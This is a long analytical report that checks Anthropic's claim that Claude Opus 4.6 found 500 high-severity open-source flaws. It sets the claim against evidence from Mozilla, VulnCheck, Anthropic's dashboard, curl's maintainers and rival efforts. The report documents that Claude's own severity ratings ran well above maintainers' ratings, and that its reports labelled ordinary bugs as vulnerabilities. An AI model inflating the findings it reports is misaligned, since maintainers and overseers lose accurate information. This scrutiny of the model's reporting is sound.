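Anthropic's record supports some of what Carlini said about the search. Its title includes "cgif_fuzzer", evidently the name of a fuzzing harness, and it lists the discovery date as 18 December 2025, seven weeks before the announcement. Anthropic told the maintainer on 19 January 2026, and a patch came out the same day.

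Other details conflict with the February account. Anthropic credits the find to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and says the flaw was identified by static analysis and "not yet dynamically reproduced". Yet Carlini and colleagues had singled out the proof of concept that Opus 4.6 wrote for CGIF as the remarkable part. Two models may have found the same flaw, or Anthropic may have recorded the finding incorrectly when it added it to its tracker in March. There is little doubt that the flaw is real, since the explanation makes sense and the maintainer fixed it, but it's unclear which model deserves the credit.

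### What Anthropic left out

Carlini and colleagues named only three of the projects they searched. They did not say how long the search took, what it cost, how many candidates Claude produced, how many of those were false, or what they counted as high severity. They gave no CVE numbers or links to the fixes for the three examples, and people in Goodin's thread had to hunt for the relevant commits.

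There was a good reason not to name most of the projects, since attackers would have learned which software had unfixed flaws. That reason doesn't apply to the missing totals, which would have revealed little.

We can't tell how efficient the search was without knowing its cost or the number of runs. If the team ran the model 20 times on each of 1,000 entry points, it made 20,000 runs, or 40 for each of the 500 flaws. At a hypothetical $5 per run, each flaw would have cost $200. With 5,000 entry points, each would have cost $1,000. Both figures are well below the roughly $6,600 per planted flaw in DARPA's final, but at $50 per run, the larger search would have cost $10,000 per flaw. Carlini said he had spent "lots of money" on some of this work, but also that he didn't have to pay for the model himself.

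The number of candidates is missing, and one commenter in the thread asked whether Claude had flagged 500 flaws, 5,000 or 5,000,000. The number matters less here than for a tool that sends its warnings straight to developers, because the sanitizer can discard bad inputs with little effort. But people still had to review whatever survived the automatic steps. If they rejected half of it, repeating the exercise would take twice as many expert hours as the total of 500 suggests.

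The missing severity criteria are a bigger gap, since Anthropic described all 500 flaws as high-severity. According to Axios, the flaws ranged from ones that could crash a system to ones that could corrupt memory. Under CVSS, a flaw that only lets a malicious file crash a program on someone's own computer would usually rate as medium, while one that lets an attacker run code there would usually rate as high. Carlini and colleagues didn't say whether they used CVSS or how they treated flaws that had only been shown to cause a crash. In the CGIF record, the "high" rating is Claude's own, and the spaces for ratings from an outside security firm and the maintainer are empty.

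They called Opus 4.6 "notably better" than earlier models at finding serious flaws, but did not report how many an earlier model found in the same projects with the same number of runs. Carlini said on Security Cryptography Whatever that he thought the bigger jump had come one version earlier, with Claude Opus 4.5.

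## What became of the 500: patches, public records and outside checks

On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Malcolm looked for public traces of the 500 flaws. Anthropic had described only three, in GhostScript, OpenSC and CGIF. None seemed to have a CVE, and only the CGIF fix had reached an official release. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about how much these flaws mattered, and whether the rest of the 500 also lacked CVEs.

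Other readers had already dismissed the claim. In Dan Goodin's thread, a commenter named rootwyrm called it "pure fantasy", and many people on the forum Hacker News took it for an advertisement. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, told them not to bet against language models on this task, in a comment that Willison (2026) republished. He argued that these models are unusually well suited to finding flaws because most flaws follow known patterns, the public record of old ones is huge, and the model can test each guess and learn from the result. He also thought AI companies had no reason to fake results because they were rich enough to pay for real ones.

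This is a good argument that Claude could have found 500 flaws, but it doesn't establish whether these 500 were real or serious, since a company can find many real flaws and still overrate their severity.

We can't infer much from the missing CVEs either, because someone has to decide to assign one, and Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Two later findings in the same projects, both by the newer model Claude Mythos Preview, show how little a CVE can mean. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* records a flaw that Trail of Bits confirmed and rated high. The firm sent GhostScript's developers an input that triggers it, and they released a patch 46 days later, but the record lists no CVE. The flaw in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026) has one, although everyone who assessed it rated it low and the report included no input to trigger it.

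### Mozilla's verdict on the Firefox flaws

The best outside check on Opus 4.6 came from Mozilla, because Firefox's developers decided which findings were vulnerabilities and how serious they were. Ben Asher and colleagues first asked Claude to find known CVEs in old versions of Firefox. Claude reproduced a high percentage of them, but it may have seen some in its training data. The team therefore had it look for unreported flaws in the current version.

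After 20 minutes Claude reported a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. This is a bug in which a program mistakenly uses memory it has already given up. If an attacker has since put data there, the program may act on it. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw before the team reported it. By then Claude had produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

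Mozilla asked the team to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security. In two weeks the team scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and filed 112 reports. These revealed 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. That is equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Firefox 148 included most of the fixes.

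Mozilla had asked for unfiltered crashes and, according to Carlini, confirmed all of the other 90 reports as bugs, so they weren't necessarily mistakes. But only a fifth of all the reports led to vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's 500 had also been unfiltered crashes, the same ratio would leave about 100. The number of vulnerabilities among the 500 therefore depends heavily on how strictly Anthropic's researchers filtered them before announcing the total.

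Even for these 22 flaws, severity depends on who rates it. The security company VulnCheck lists 22 Firefox CVEs that were made public on 24 February and credit the same team, so they are almost certainly the same flaws. By CVSS score, 21 of the 22 are high or critical, compared with 14 by Mozilla's ratings.

Ben Asher and colleagues also tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws it had found, and it was much worse at this than at finding them. They spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts. Claude succeeded in only two cases, both in a test version of the browser without the sandbox that normally contains such attacks.

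Mozilla's verdict confirms that Opus 4.6 can find serious flaws in well-tested software, but it doesn't confirm the 500, which were in other projects.

### The first count of public records

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck then tried to work out what Anthropic's researchers had found so far. Anthropic had published no full list, so he searched the CVE database for the word "Anthropic" and read every match.

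There were 75 records. In 35 of them, Anthropic's own tools were the software with the flaw. The other 40 credited Anthropic or researchers working with it:

| Product | CVEs |
| --- | --- |
| Firefox | 28 |
| wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections | 9 |
| FreeBSD, NGINX Plus and OpenSSL | 1 each |

None of the 40 was in GhostScript, OpenSC or CGIF. The Firefox flaws came from the work with Mozilla, and most of the others came from a joint project with the security firm Calif.io, so probably few if any were among the original 500.

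This count was bound to be low. The authorities that assign CVEs fill in the credits in different ways, so a record may not mention Anthropic even if Claude found the flaw. Garrity also published the count on 15 April, when the 90-day deadline was still three weeks away for flaws that Anthropic reported on the day of the announcement, and further away for any it reported later. The count shows that outsiders still had almost no way to check the 500, but it does not show that the flaws were false.

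### Anthropic's dashboard

When Anthropic opened its public dashboard on 22 May, it had reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. It called these findings "disclosed", meaning only that the maintainers had received a report. The details were not necessarily public.

A candidate can reach a maintainer by two routes. Anthropic may pass it to one of six outside security firms, which try to reproduce the flaw, rate its severity and write the report. Or Anthropic may send it directly, without this independent check. Anthropic gave these totals on 2 November:

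| Stage | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| All findings reported, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |
| Identifiers assigned, not all of them public yet | 733 (230 CVEs and 503 GHSAs) |

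These appear to be the latest figures, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still used them on 30 November.

The 94.2 per cent true positive rate covers only about a sixth of the candidates. It is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the reports that maintainers receive, because Anthropic sent 63 per cent of those reports without outside review. There are more identifiers than patches because a finding may have two identifiers, or get one before it is fixed.

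We can't identify the original 500 in these totals because the totals cover every Claude model and every finding since 1 November 2025, and Anthropic does not mark which findings it counted in February. The individual records name a model, but conflicting accounts of which model found the CGIF flaw suggest that these labels aren't always reliable.

If the dashboard included all of the 500, the May figures show that Anthropic knew of patches for at most 97 of them, less than a fifth, three and a half months after the announcement. But it may not have included them all. According to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), only 467 of the 1,596 reports concerned findings that had been validated before they were reported, so it isn't clear that the maintainers had received all 500 by then.

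In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) thought the shortage of patches suggested "something fishy about the data". Many of the reports were only weeks old, which could explain the shortage. But by November Anthropic knew of only 629 patches in total. Even if all of these were for the 1,596 findings reported by May, about 60 per cent of those findings would still have had no known patch more than five months later, unless many were duplicates.

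The number of unreported candidates has also grown, from about 21,400 on 22 May to 32,900 on 2 November. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at the pace it had managed so far. Between May and November, however, Anthropic reported an average of about 21 findings a day, while its models added about 91 candidates a day. Not all of these candidates are real or distinct flaws, but people still have to work out which ones are.

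### Hash commitments

Anthropic wants to prove that it has found a flaw without telling attackers what the flaw is. Its solution is a ledger of hash commitments, which work like this:

1. Anthropic puts the details of a finding in a file. These may include the project, the location of the flaw, a description and the severity ratings.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3-512, a hash function that turns any file into a code of 128 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file.
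3. Anthropic publishes the code in the ledger. Once it has reported the flaw, it adds the status and severity ratings.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the file through the same function and check that the code matches.

A match proves that nobody has changed the file since Anthropic published the code, but not that the flaw is real or that Anthropic found it on the date it gives. Anthropic also promises never to remove a code, which would keep it from quietly dropping a finding that turns out to be wrong.

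The value of a commitment depends on what the file contains. The file for the GhostScript flaw above has no location, description, technical details or proof of concept, so the code commits Anthropic to little more than a title, a type of flaw and a severity rating. The OpenSC file is slightly better because it names the faulty function and describes the mistake in a sentence.

### Totals that did not match

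At the end of August 2026 Anthropic updated the ledger for the first time since its launch. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the new entries with the other figures on the site and found that they didn't agree:

| What Garrity counted | Main ledger | Elsewhere on the dashboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patched findings | 202 | 421 |
| CVEs | 82 | 70 |
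| GHSAs | 77 | 49 |

Garrity wondered whether an AI had helped compile the ledger without people checking it properly. Maintainers had also fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. This is a predictable result of the delay, because other people are searching the same code with similar tools.

Anthropic's notes explain some of this by saying that it lists an identifier only after the disclosure window has closed and the responsible authority has published the record, so the lists should be shorter than the totals. But that doesn't obviously explain why two lists on the same site gave different numbers of CVEs, or why the ledger contained fewer than half of the patches. The gap in patches later widened. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Garrity had found only 217 fixed vulnerabilities,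 against the dashboard's 629.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's true positive rate, then 91.4 per cent, because the ledger contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and only 202 fixed ones. This objection is weaker, because a withdrawn entry may still describe a real flaw. Anthropic withdraws entries when it retracts a finding, but also when it edits the details, since the edited file needs a new code. The true positive rate also depends on whether the outside firms thought a flaw was real, not on whether anyone has fixed it yet.

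Garrity was right to be suspicious about the records, though. In the November update, three of Anthropic's totals were lower than a month earlier: all reported findings, those it had reported directly, and those that maintainers had acknowledged. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many reported findings that duplicated its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. It didn't say how many there were. Some maintainers had presumably received the same flaw from Anthropic more than once, and triage should prevent that wasted work.

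### How serious the flaws were

Garrity's most important result for the February claim was that Claude tended to rate severity higher than maintainers did. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

Anthropic says maintainers often have their own rules for severity, which Claude doesn't have access to when it rates a bug. One project may treat a crash as critical because it runs a server that must never stop, while another may treat the same crash as an ordinary bug. According to Anthropic, the outside firms take this context into account, so their ratings tend to be lower than Claude's.

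The dashboard's comparison supports this only in part. Of the 1,868 findings that both Claude and a firm had rated, 88 per cent got the same rating from both. The firms rated fewer findings critical, 189 to Claude's 302, but the share rated either high or critical was almost the same, at 77 per cent for Claude and 76 per cent for the firms. Either the firms don't know the maintainers' rules as well as Anthropic suggests, or the maintainers in Garrity's sample were unusually strict. The firms may also have leaned towards Claude's rating if they saw it before giving their own.

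If maintainers lowered the ratings of the 500 in the same proportion as in Garrity's sample, about 280 would still be high or critical. This estimate is rough, because Garrity's sample came from several models and included only flaws that a maintainer had rated. Still, it suggests that calling all 500 flaws "high-severity" probably overstated their severity, even if every flaw was real.

### The experience of curl

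The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool led by Daniel Stenberg, have published more than most about receiving these reports. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the rewards curl had offered for bug reports since 2019 would stop on 31 January 2026.

curl ended its bug bounty because of a flood of worthless reports written with AI. According to LWN, Stenberg had asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't work because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. After the bounty ended, curl briefly took security reports on GitHub, then returned to HackerOne, its old platform, on 1 March without offering rewards, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*.

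In May the curl project received a report that someone else had produced by running Mythos Preview on its 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three were false positives that described documented limitations, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with very few false positives.

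Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", though he judged AI tools in general to be far better than traditional code analysers. Earlier scans, mainly with the tools of AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more CVEs. The comparison puts Mythos at a disadvantage because the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs, and Mythos seems to have had only one scan.

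After the Mythos scan, people in the curl community kept searching, and a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One was 25 years old, so it was presumably in the code Mythos scanned. A short list of findings from one scan is therefore poor evidence that a program is nearly free of flaws.

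The largest test came in November, after curl had joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) presented it partly as a response to the shortage of people to check findings. Projects that join receive reports that no person has reviewed, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, points out. On 5 November curl's maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Claude had rated one medium and the other 44 low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

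| Verdict | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability, rated low | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

For the finding in the last row, the suggested patch would have created the very vulnerability that the report warned about.

These results help to explain how Anthropic can report a true positive rate above 90 per cent while maintainers complain. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91 per cent) pointed to a real problem, close to the rate on the dashboard, but the maintainers considered only 11 per cent to be vulnerabilities. Stenberg called the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to use the word vulnerability. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as one, so somewhat more of the findings would probably have qualified a year earlier.

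Anthropic's tools have also found a much worse bug in curl, a use-after-free in the code for uploading files over HTTP/2. Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, found it with OSS Scanner. A malicious server could use it to run code on the uploader's computer. Stenberg counts it among curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The project rated it high rather than critical because an attack needs several unlikely conditions, including an upload of roughly the right size, and would most likely just crash the program.

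The worthless reports that ended the bounty had almost disappeared by the spring of 2026, and the difficulty now is the number of good ones. *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, a response to Anthropic's February announcement, had warned that an influx of reports would create a huge amount of work even if every one was correct. By November curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent, and Stenberg described the main maintainers as strained and overloaded. Since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that others can help assess and fix them. The maintainers accepted the risk that this will give attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

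## The four efforts compared on scale, autonomy and verification

DARPA published enough about its contest for outsiders to work out what each flaw cost to find and how many the systems missed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic left out much of this information, which limits any comparison with the 500 flaws Claude Opus 4.6 found.

| Effort | Dates | Model | Software searched | Flaws sought | Headline count and stage | Verified by | Cost |
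| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Sleep | First find October 2024; batch of 20 announced August 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024; later version not published | SQLite, then FFmpeg, ImageMagick, Redis and others; number of projects not published | Memory corruption in SQLite; otherwise not published | 20 reported to maintainers | Google's experts | Not published |
| AIxCC final | August 2025, about 143 hours | Each team's choice | 24 projects in C and Java | Planted flaws of 34 types, plus any real ones | 54 of 63 planted flaws found; 18 real flaws found | Automatic scoring; the security firm Ada Logics for real flaws | $359,000 |
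| Aardvark | Announced October 2025, after several months' use | GPT-5 | Customers' code and open-source projects; number not published | Any kind | 10 flaws with CVEs | OpenAI's sandbox, then whoever assigned the CVE | Not published |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Announced February 2026; dates of search not published | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly OSS-Fuzz projects; number not published | Memory corruption | More than 500 validated | Anthropic's staff and outside researchers it brought in | Not published |

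The efforts overlap more than the table shows. According to Zhang and colleagues, about 94 per cent of the AIxCC finalists' spending on language models went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so DARPA's final partly tested earlier GPT and Claude models inside the finalists' systems. Google's August batch is harder to link to a specific model, because Heather Adkins said only that Big Sleep was "powered by Gemini", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*.

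### Ratios at different stages

Anthropic's count of 500 flaws is 25 times Big Sleep's 20, about 28 times the 18 real flaws in DARPA's final, and 50 times Aardvark's ten CVEs, but these ratios compare counts taken at different stages. Anthropic had validated its 500 flaws and only begun to report them, whereas Google had already reported its 20 and OpenAI's ten had public identifiers. The third column below uses counts from roughly the same stage.

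| Compared with | Simple ratio | Same-stage ratio | Counts behind the same-stage ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Sleep | 25 | 23 | 467 Anthropic findings validated and then reported by May 2026, against 20 |
| AIxCC final | 28 | 19 | 500 validated flaws, against the 27 real ones that Ada Logics reproduced |
| Aardvark | 50 | 4 | 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic by mid-April 2026, against 10 |

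The comparison with Aardvark changes most. If we use OpenAI's March 2026 list, which contained 16 identifiers, the ratio falls to 2.5.

Even that ratio overstates the February search's results, because most of the 40 CVEs on VulnCheck's list came from Anthropic's separate work on Firefox and with Calif.io. Claude Mythos Preview found one of the rest, a flaw in FreeBSD. Counting only the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found in two weeks gives a ratio of 1.4 to OpenAI's 16. Nobody has publicly traced any of the 40 CVEs to the original 500 flaws, so counting only CVEs traced to them would give a ratio of zero.

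A count of zero CVEs is a bad measure of what Claude found, because the number depends heavily on when they are counted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Garrity's review of the first half of 2026 found 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, about three times the April total.

The same-stage ratio for Big Sleep is weak for a different reason: Garrity's figure of 467 covers all of Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, and we don't know how many of the 500 it includes. We can conclude from it that Anthropic eventually sent maintainers far more checked findings than Google had announced in August 2025, but not that Opus 4.6 found them all.

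Anthropic's total of 500 probably does not include the 112 Firefox reports it sent to Mozilla, although Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) says that it does. Anthropic said it had validated all of the 500, but it sent most of the Firefox reports without validating them. It also called Firefox a harder test than the open-source software it had used before, which suggests that the two searches were separate. If the total did include the Firefox reports, about 90 of which did not concern security, it would contain only about 410 vulnerabilities, and the ratio to Big Sleep's 20 would fall from 25 to about 20.

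### Differences that ratios cannot correct

A larger search will usually find more flaws, even with the same tool. Anthropic did not say how many projects it searched, so we don't know whether Claude found ten flaws in each of 50 projects or one flaw in each of 500. Google did not say how many projects Big Sleep examined without finding anything.

If Anthropic's recorded discovery date for the CGIF flaw is right, its search lasted at least seven weeks, about eight times as long as DARPA's final. The finalists had to divide their time among 48 challenges, while Anthropic's researchers could keep running Claude until they were satisfied with the results.

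In its Firefox work, Anthropic spent about $2,000 in model usage on each of the two working exploits. It said that finding a vulnerability was about ten times cheaper, which suggests around $200 per flaw. In DARPA's final, Theori spent about $940 per correct proof and Team Atlanta about $2,400. The DARPA figures also cover cloud computing and patch writing, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. None of the figures includes the salaries of the people who built the systems or checked the findings.

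The simple ratio of 25 doesn't account for severity, so it could be too high or too low. Google's 20 flaws ranged from low to high impact, while Anthropic described all of its 500 as high-severity. If five of Google's were high, the ratio for high-severity flaws would be 100. But an outside review may have lowered some of Anthropic's ratings. The Next Web reports that by May 2026 reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of the candidates that Anthropic's later project had classed as high or critical, but agreed with that rating for only 1,094 (63 per cent). At that rate, about 320 of the 500 would remain high or critical, not far from the rough estimate of 280 based on maintainers' ratings.

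Anthropic also chose flaws that are easy to confirm. If an expert needed one hour to check a memory error that comes with a crashing input and five hours to check a suspicious login rule, a team with 500 hours could validate 500 memory errors or 100 login flaws, even if its model found both equally well. Aardvark looked for both types, so confirming its findings probably required more human judgement per flaw.

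People can also disagree about what counts as one flaw. The AIxCC organisers planted five overflows in one function of the program shadowsocks-libev and counted them as five vulnerabilities, although they differed only in their line numbers. Three teams fixed some of them without a proof for each, because their systems recognised the repeated mistake. A maintainer might reasonably have treated all five as one problem. Anthropic removed duplicates from the 500 but didn't say what it counted as a duplicate.

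### Autonomy task by task

| Task | Big Sleep | AIxCC final | Aardvark | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the software | People | Organisers | The user, or OpenAI's staff | People |
| Supplying a starting hint | People, for both SQLite finds; not published for the 20 | Organisers, in 32 of 48 challenges | New commits, automatically | People supplied an entry point but no suspected flaw |
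| Building the scaffold | People | Teams, over two years | OpenAI's staff | Almost none |
| Reproducing the flaw | Agent | System | Agent, where possible | Claude, then a rerun on a clean machine |
| Rating severity | Not fully published | Not part of the contest | Agent; the user can change it | Claude ranked the crashes; people reviewed them |
| Reporting to an outside maintainer | People | People, after the contest | People | People |
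| Patching | Maintainers | System | Agent proposes, a person decides | People, by hand at first |

The AIxCC finalists worked without human help for the whole final. They could use the internet during the rounds only to reach approved language models and to get what they needed to build their software, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its winning system.

However, human engineers had done a great deal of work beforehand. The teams had tested their systems in three unscored practice rounds, and Shellphish's system had 53 components and a purpose-built platform to run them. The software had to decide which challenge to work on, when to stop, which crashes were duplicates and whether to submit a patch. Many of these decisions had little to do with recognising a flaw, but a mistake in any of them could ruin a team's score.

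The situation was almost reversed with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers wrote very little special software, and Claude decided for itself whether to read the code, run a fuzzer or look through old changes. But the researchers started the runs, reviewed the surviving crashes, wrote the first patches and contacted the maintainers. They could also repeat a run that had gone wrong. Opus 4.6 therefore showed that it could find flaws with little preparation, but not that it could manage a long search across many projects unattended.

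Which of these is more useful depends on the job. Someone searching a thousand unfamiliar projects would benefit greatly from not having to prepare a separate system for each. A company that wants to check every change overnight needs software that runs reliably without supervision, and Aardvark is closer to that.

The hints also varied in how much they narrowed the search. In DARPA's contest, the recent changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. Even the longest would amount to less than 0.6 per cent of the data-transfer tool curl, which has 240,000 lines. The systems could start from the change, though they often had to read other code to understand it.

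Claude had no comparable list of suspicious lines, but its fuzzing harnesses showed which code received outside input. Aardvark was more independent than Opus 4.6 on this task because it had to work this out itself when writing its threat model, although OpenAI lets users correct the threat model.

Users can also change Aardvark's severity ratings, and the agent can use those corrections in later scans. This makes it less independent but probably more accurate, since a customer knows that a flaw in the payment system matters more than one in an abandoned test page. The AIxCC systems did not have to judge severity because the organisers awarded no points for it.

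No published account describes any of these systems contacting an outside maintainer by itself. Except in the AI Cyber Challenge, people still decided which patches to use, even when a model wrote them. For example, Claude wrote the proposed patch that accompanied Anthropic's first Firefox report, and the researchers then validated it.

### How much each kind of verification proves

A maintainer's acceptance is the best evidence that a flaw found in real software matters. The next best is review by a hired security firm, then review by the finder's own staff, then reproduction in a sandbox. An answer key, which lists the flaws known to be in a test, is the best way to measure what a tool missed, but it can't be used to assess a newly discovered flaw.

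| Method | Where it was used | Errors it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance by maintainers | Firefox | A harmless problem that the maintainer fixes anyway; a serious one that the maintainer underrates |
| Review by hired firms | AIxCC's real flaws; some of Anthropic's later findings | A flaw outside the project's own definition of a vulnerability |
| Review by the finder's staff | Big Sleep's 20; the 500 | The same error, plus inflated ratings that no outsider can check |
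| Sandbox reproduction | All four efforts, in some form | A real crash with no security impact; a crash caused by a faulty harness |
| Answer key | AIxCC's planted flaws; Aardvark's 92 per cent | Tasks that are much easier or harder than real ones; mistakes in the key itself |

A great advantage of automatic scoring against an answer key is that the tool's owner can't decide which results to count. In the AIxCC final, the organisers' checks rejected 21 of the 55 distinct proofs that Theori's system submitted. If Theori had reported all 55, it would have overstated its total by more than 60 per cent.

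The answer key was less useful for judging patches. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand the patches that had passed every automatic test, which took a person-week for each of the two patching agents. The language models had cost $120 for one agent and $222 for the other, so checking the patches almost certainly cost more than writing them. The answer key also needed checking, since DARPA corrected its total from 70 planted flaws to 63.

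Sandbox reproduction takes few resources and filters out many hallucinated flaws. It can also reject real flaws if the test is too simple, as happened with the systemd flaw in some AIxCC systems. The organisers guarded against this by running each proof 100 times by default.

The contest also suggests that a model's opinion is a poor substitute for reproducing a bug. Shellphish used a language model to judge the 13 static-analysis warnings and got nine right, while 42-b3yond-6ug, which used matching proofs only as a backup, got ten. A system that called every warning valid would have got eight. Thirteen warnings are too few for a precise estimate, and newer models may do better, but the result gives some reason to doubt the first round of sorting that Claude did for Anthropic.

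Human reviewers can recognise a misleading crash or an exaggerated danger, but they may not know the project well. Anthropic acknowledged that its researchers might miss something that makes a finding in outside software a false positive. It also had an interest in announcing a large number. That doesn't imply anyone counted dishonestly, but borderline cases are easier to include when outsiders can't check them. Schneier later complained that Anthropic was asking people to "trust us" by withholding details of its Glasswing findings. The same complaint applies to OpenAI's 92 per cent recall figure and to Google's 20 flaws at the time they were announced.

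Hired firms are a useful improvement because their staff did not produce the findings, but they still work for the finder and may use different standards from the maintainer. Anthropic warns that its firms could misjudge whether a finding is true, and calls the number of patches a "more reliable" measure, although patches take longer to arrive. Anthropic did not say how many of the 500 findings its outside researchers had reviewed.

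Maintainers know the software best, but their decisions are not perfect either. OpenSC's developers may have replaced strcat mainly to stop the complaints, so their patch does not prove that the flaw was dangerous. A maintainer who ignores a report may be busy. Standards also change, as when curl recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability. The strongest evidence therefore comes from maintainers who publish a verdict on every report, including rejected ones, as curl did for one large batch. Mozilla came fairly close by publishing its own severity ratings for the Firefox vulnerabilities. None of the four headline counts had this kind of evidence when it was announced.

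### A large advance or a larger effort

The best argument that Opus 4.6's February 2026 findings were a large advance is that the model needed little help. Big Sleep's first success depended on specially built tools and a selected commit, and the AIxCC teams spent two years on their systems. Opus 4.6 used ordinary tools and a simple prompt to search code that fuzzers had tested for years, and it sometimes found its own starting hint, as it did in GhostScript.

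The Firefox results support this argument because Mozilla, rather than Anthropic, judged the findings. According to Anthropic, Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, more than were reported from all sources in any single month of 2025. A weak tool would be unlikely to find that many in such a thoroughly tested browser, however often people ran it.

The best argument for a larger effort is that earlier systems could have found as many flaws if people had used them on enough projects. The table shows how many projects it would take to find 500 flaws at the rates of two earlier searches.

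| Earlier search | Flaws and projects | Flaws per project | Projects needed for 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIxCC final, all real flaws | 25 in 24 | 1.0 | 480 |
| AIxCC final, real flaws in C only | 6 in 14 | 0.4 | About 1,170 |
| FuzzingBrain after the contest, all flaws | 62 in 26 | 2.4 | About 210 |
| FuzzingBrain after the contest, high or critical only | 22 in 26 | 0.8 | About 590 |

These are rough estimates. FuzzingBrain's 26 projects include only those where it reported something. It may have searched others without success, so it would probably need more projects than the table shows. The AIxCC systems, however, spent most of their effort on planted flaws. Only eight of the 48 challenges had no planted flaw and existed purely to test whether the systems would find real ones. With more time to look for real flaws, the systems would presumably have found more per project.

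Anthropic could easily have searched several hundred projects. By May 2026 it had reported findings to 281 projects, and The Next Web says its candidate flaws rated high or critical affected more than 1,000. With free use of the model, repeated runs and a focus on flaws that were easy to confirm, its researchers might also have found hundreds with an older model.

A new tool also tends to do especially well at first because it finds the flaws that older tools missed. Google Project Zero says the fuzzer AFL was very good at finding bugs in SQLite in 2015, but seemed to have reached its limit there after years of use. Claude's large total may partly reflect a similar early advantage. That doesn't make the advance less real, since Project Zero also describes AFL's release as a "dramatic step-change". But we can't predict from a large first total how many flaws the next search will find.

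A larger effort convincingly explains why the total could be so high, but it doesn't explain the Firefox result very well. It also doesn't explain why a general-purpose model could now do work that earlier teams had needed so much special software to do. We therefore think Opus 4.6 was a real advance, mainly in how little preparation a successful search required, and that the scale of the search accounts for a large part of the 500.

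These explanations are connected, because a moderate improvement in the model can lead to a much larger search. Searching 500 projects takes an enormous amount of work if engineers have to prepare a special system for each one. When the same prompt works for all of them, most of the extra cost is computing and human review. The total can therefore be far higher even if the chance of finding a particular flaw has not increased nearly 25 times.

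Carlini and colleagues could have measured how much of Opus 4.6's result came from the size of the search and how much from a better model by running an earlier Claude model on the same entry points, with the same number of attempts and the same validation. If the earlier model had found 400 flaws, the size of the search would mostly explain the 500 that Opus 4.6 found. If it had found 20, that would have been strong evidence of a sudden improvement.

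## How fast AI bug-finding has improved: evidence up to December 2026

Anthropic published no results from an older Claude model on the projects where Opus 4.6 found the 500 flaws. However, other researchers have tested old and new models on nearly identical tasks based on past flaws. In the test most like Anthropic's search, success rates doubled or tripled from one version to the next. The number of flaws fixed in Firefox and Chrome rose more than tenfold within months, but better models account for only part of the increase.

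### CyberGym and Cybench

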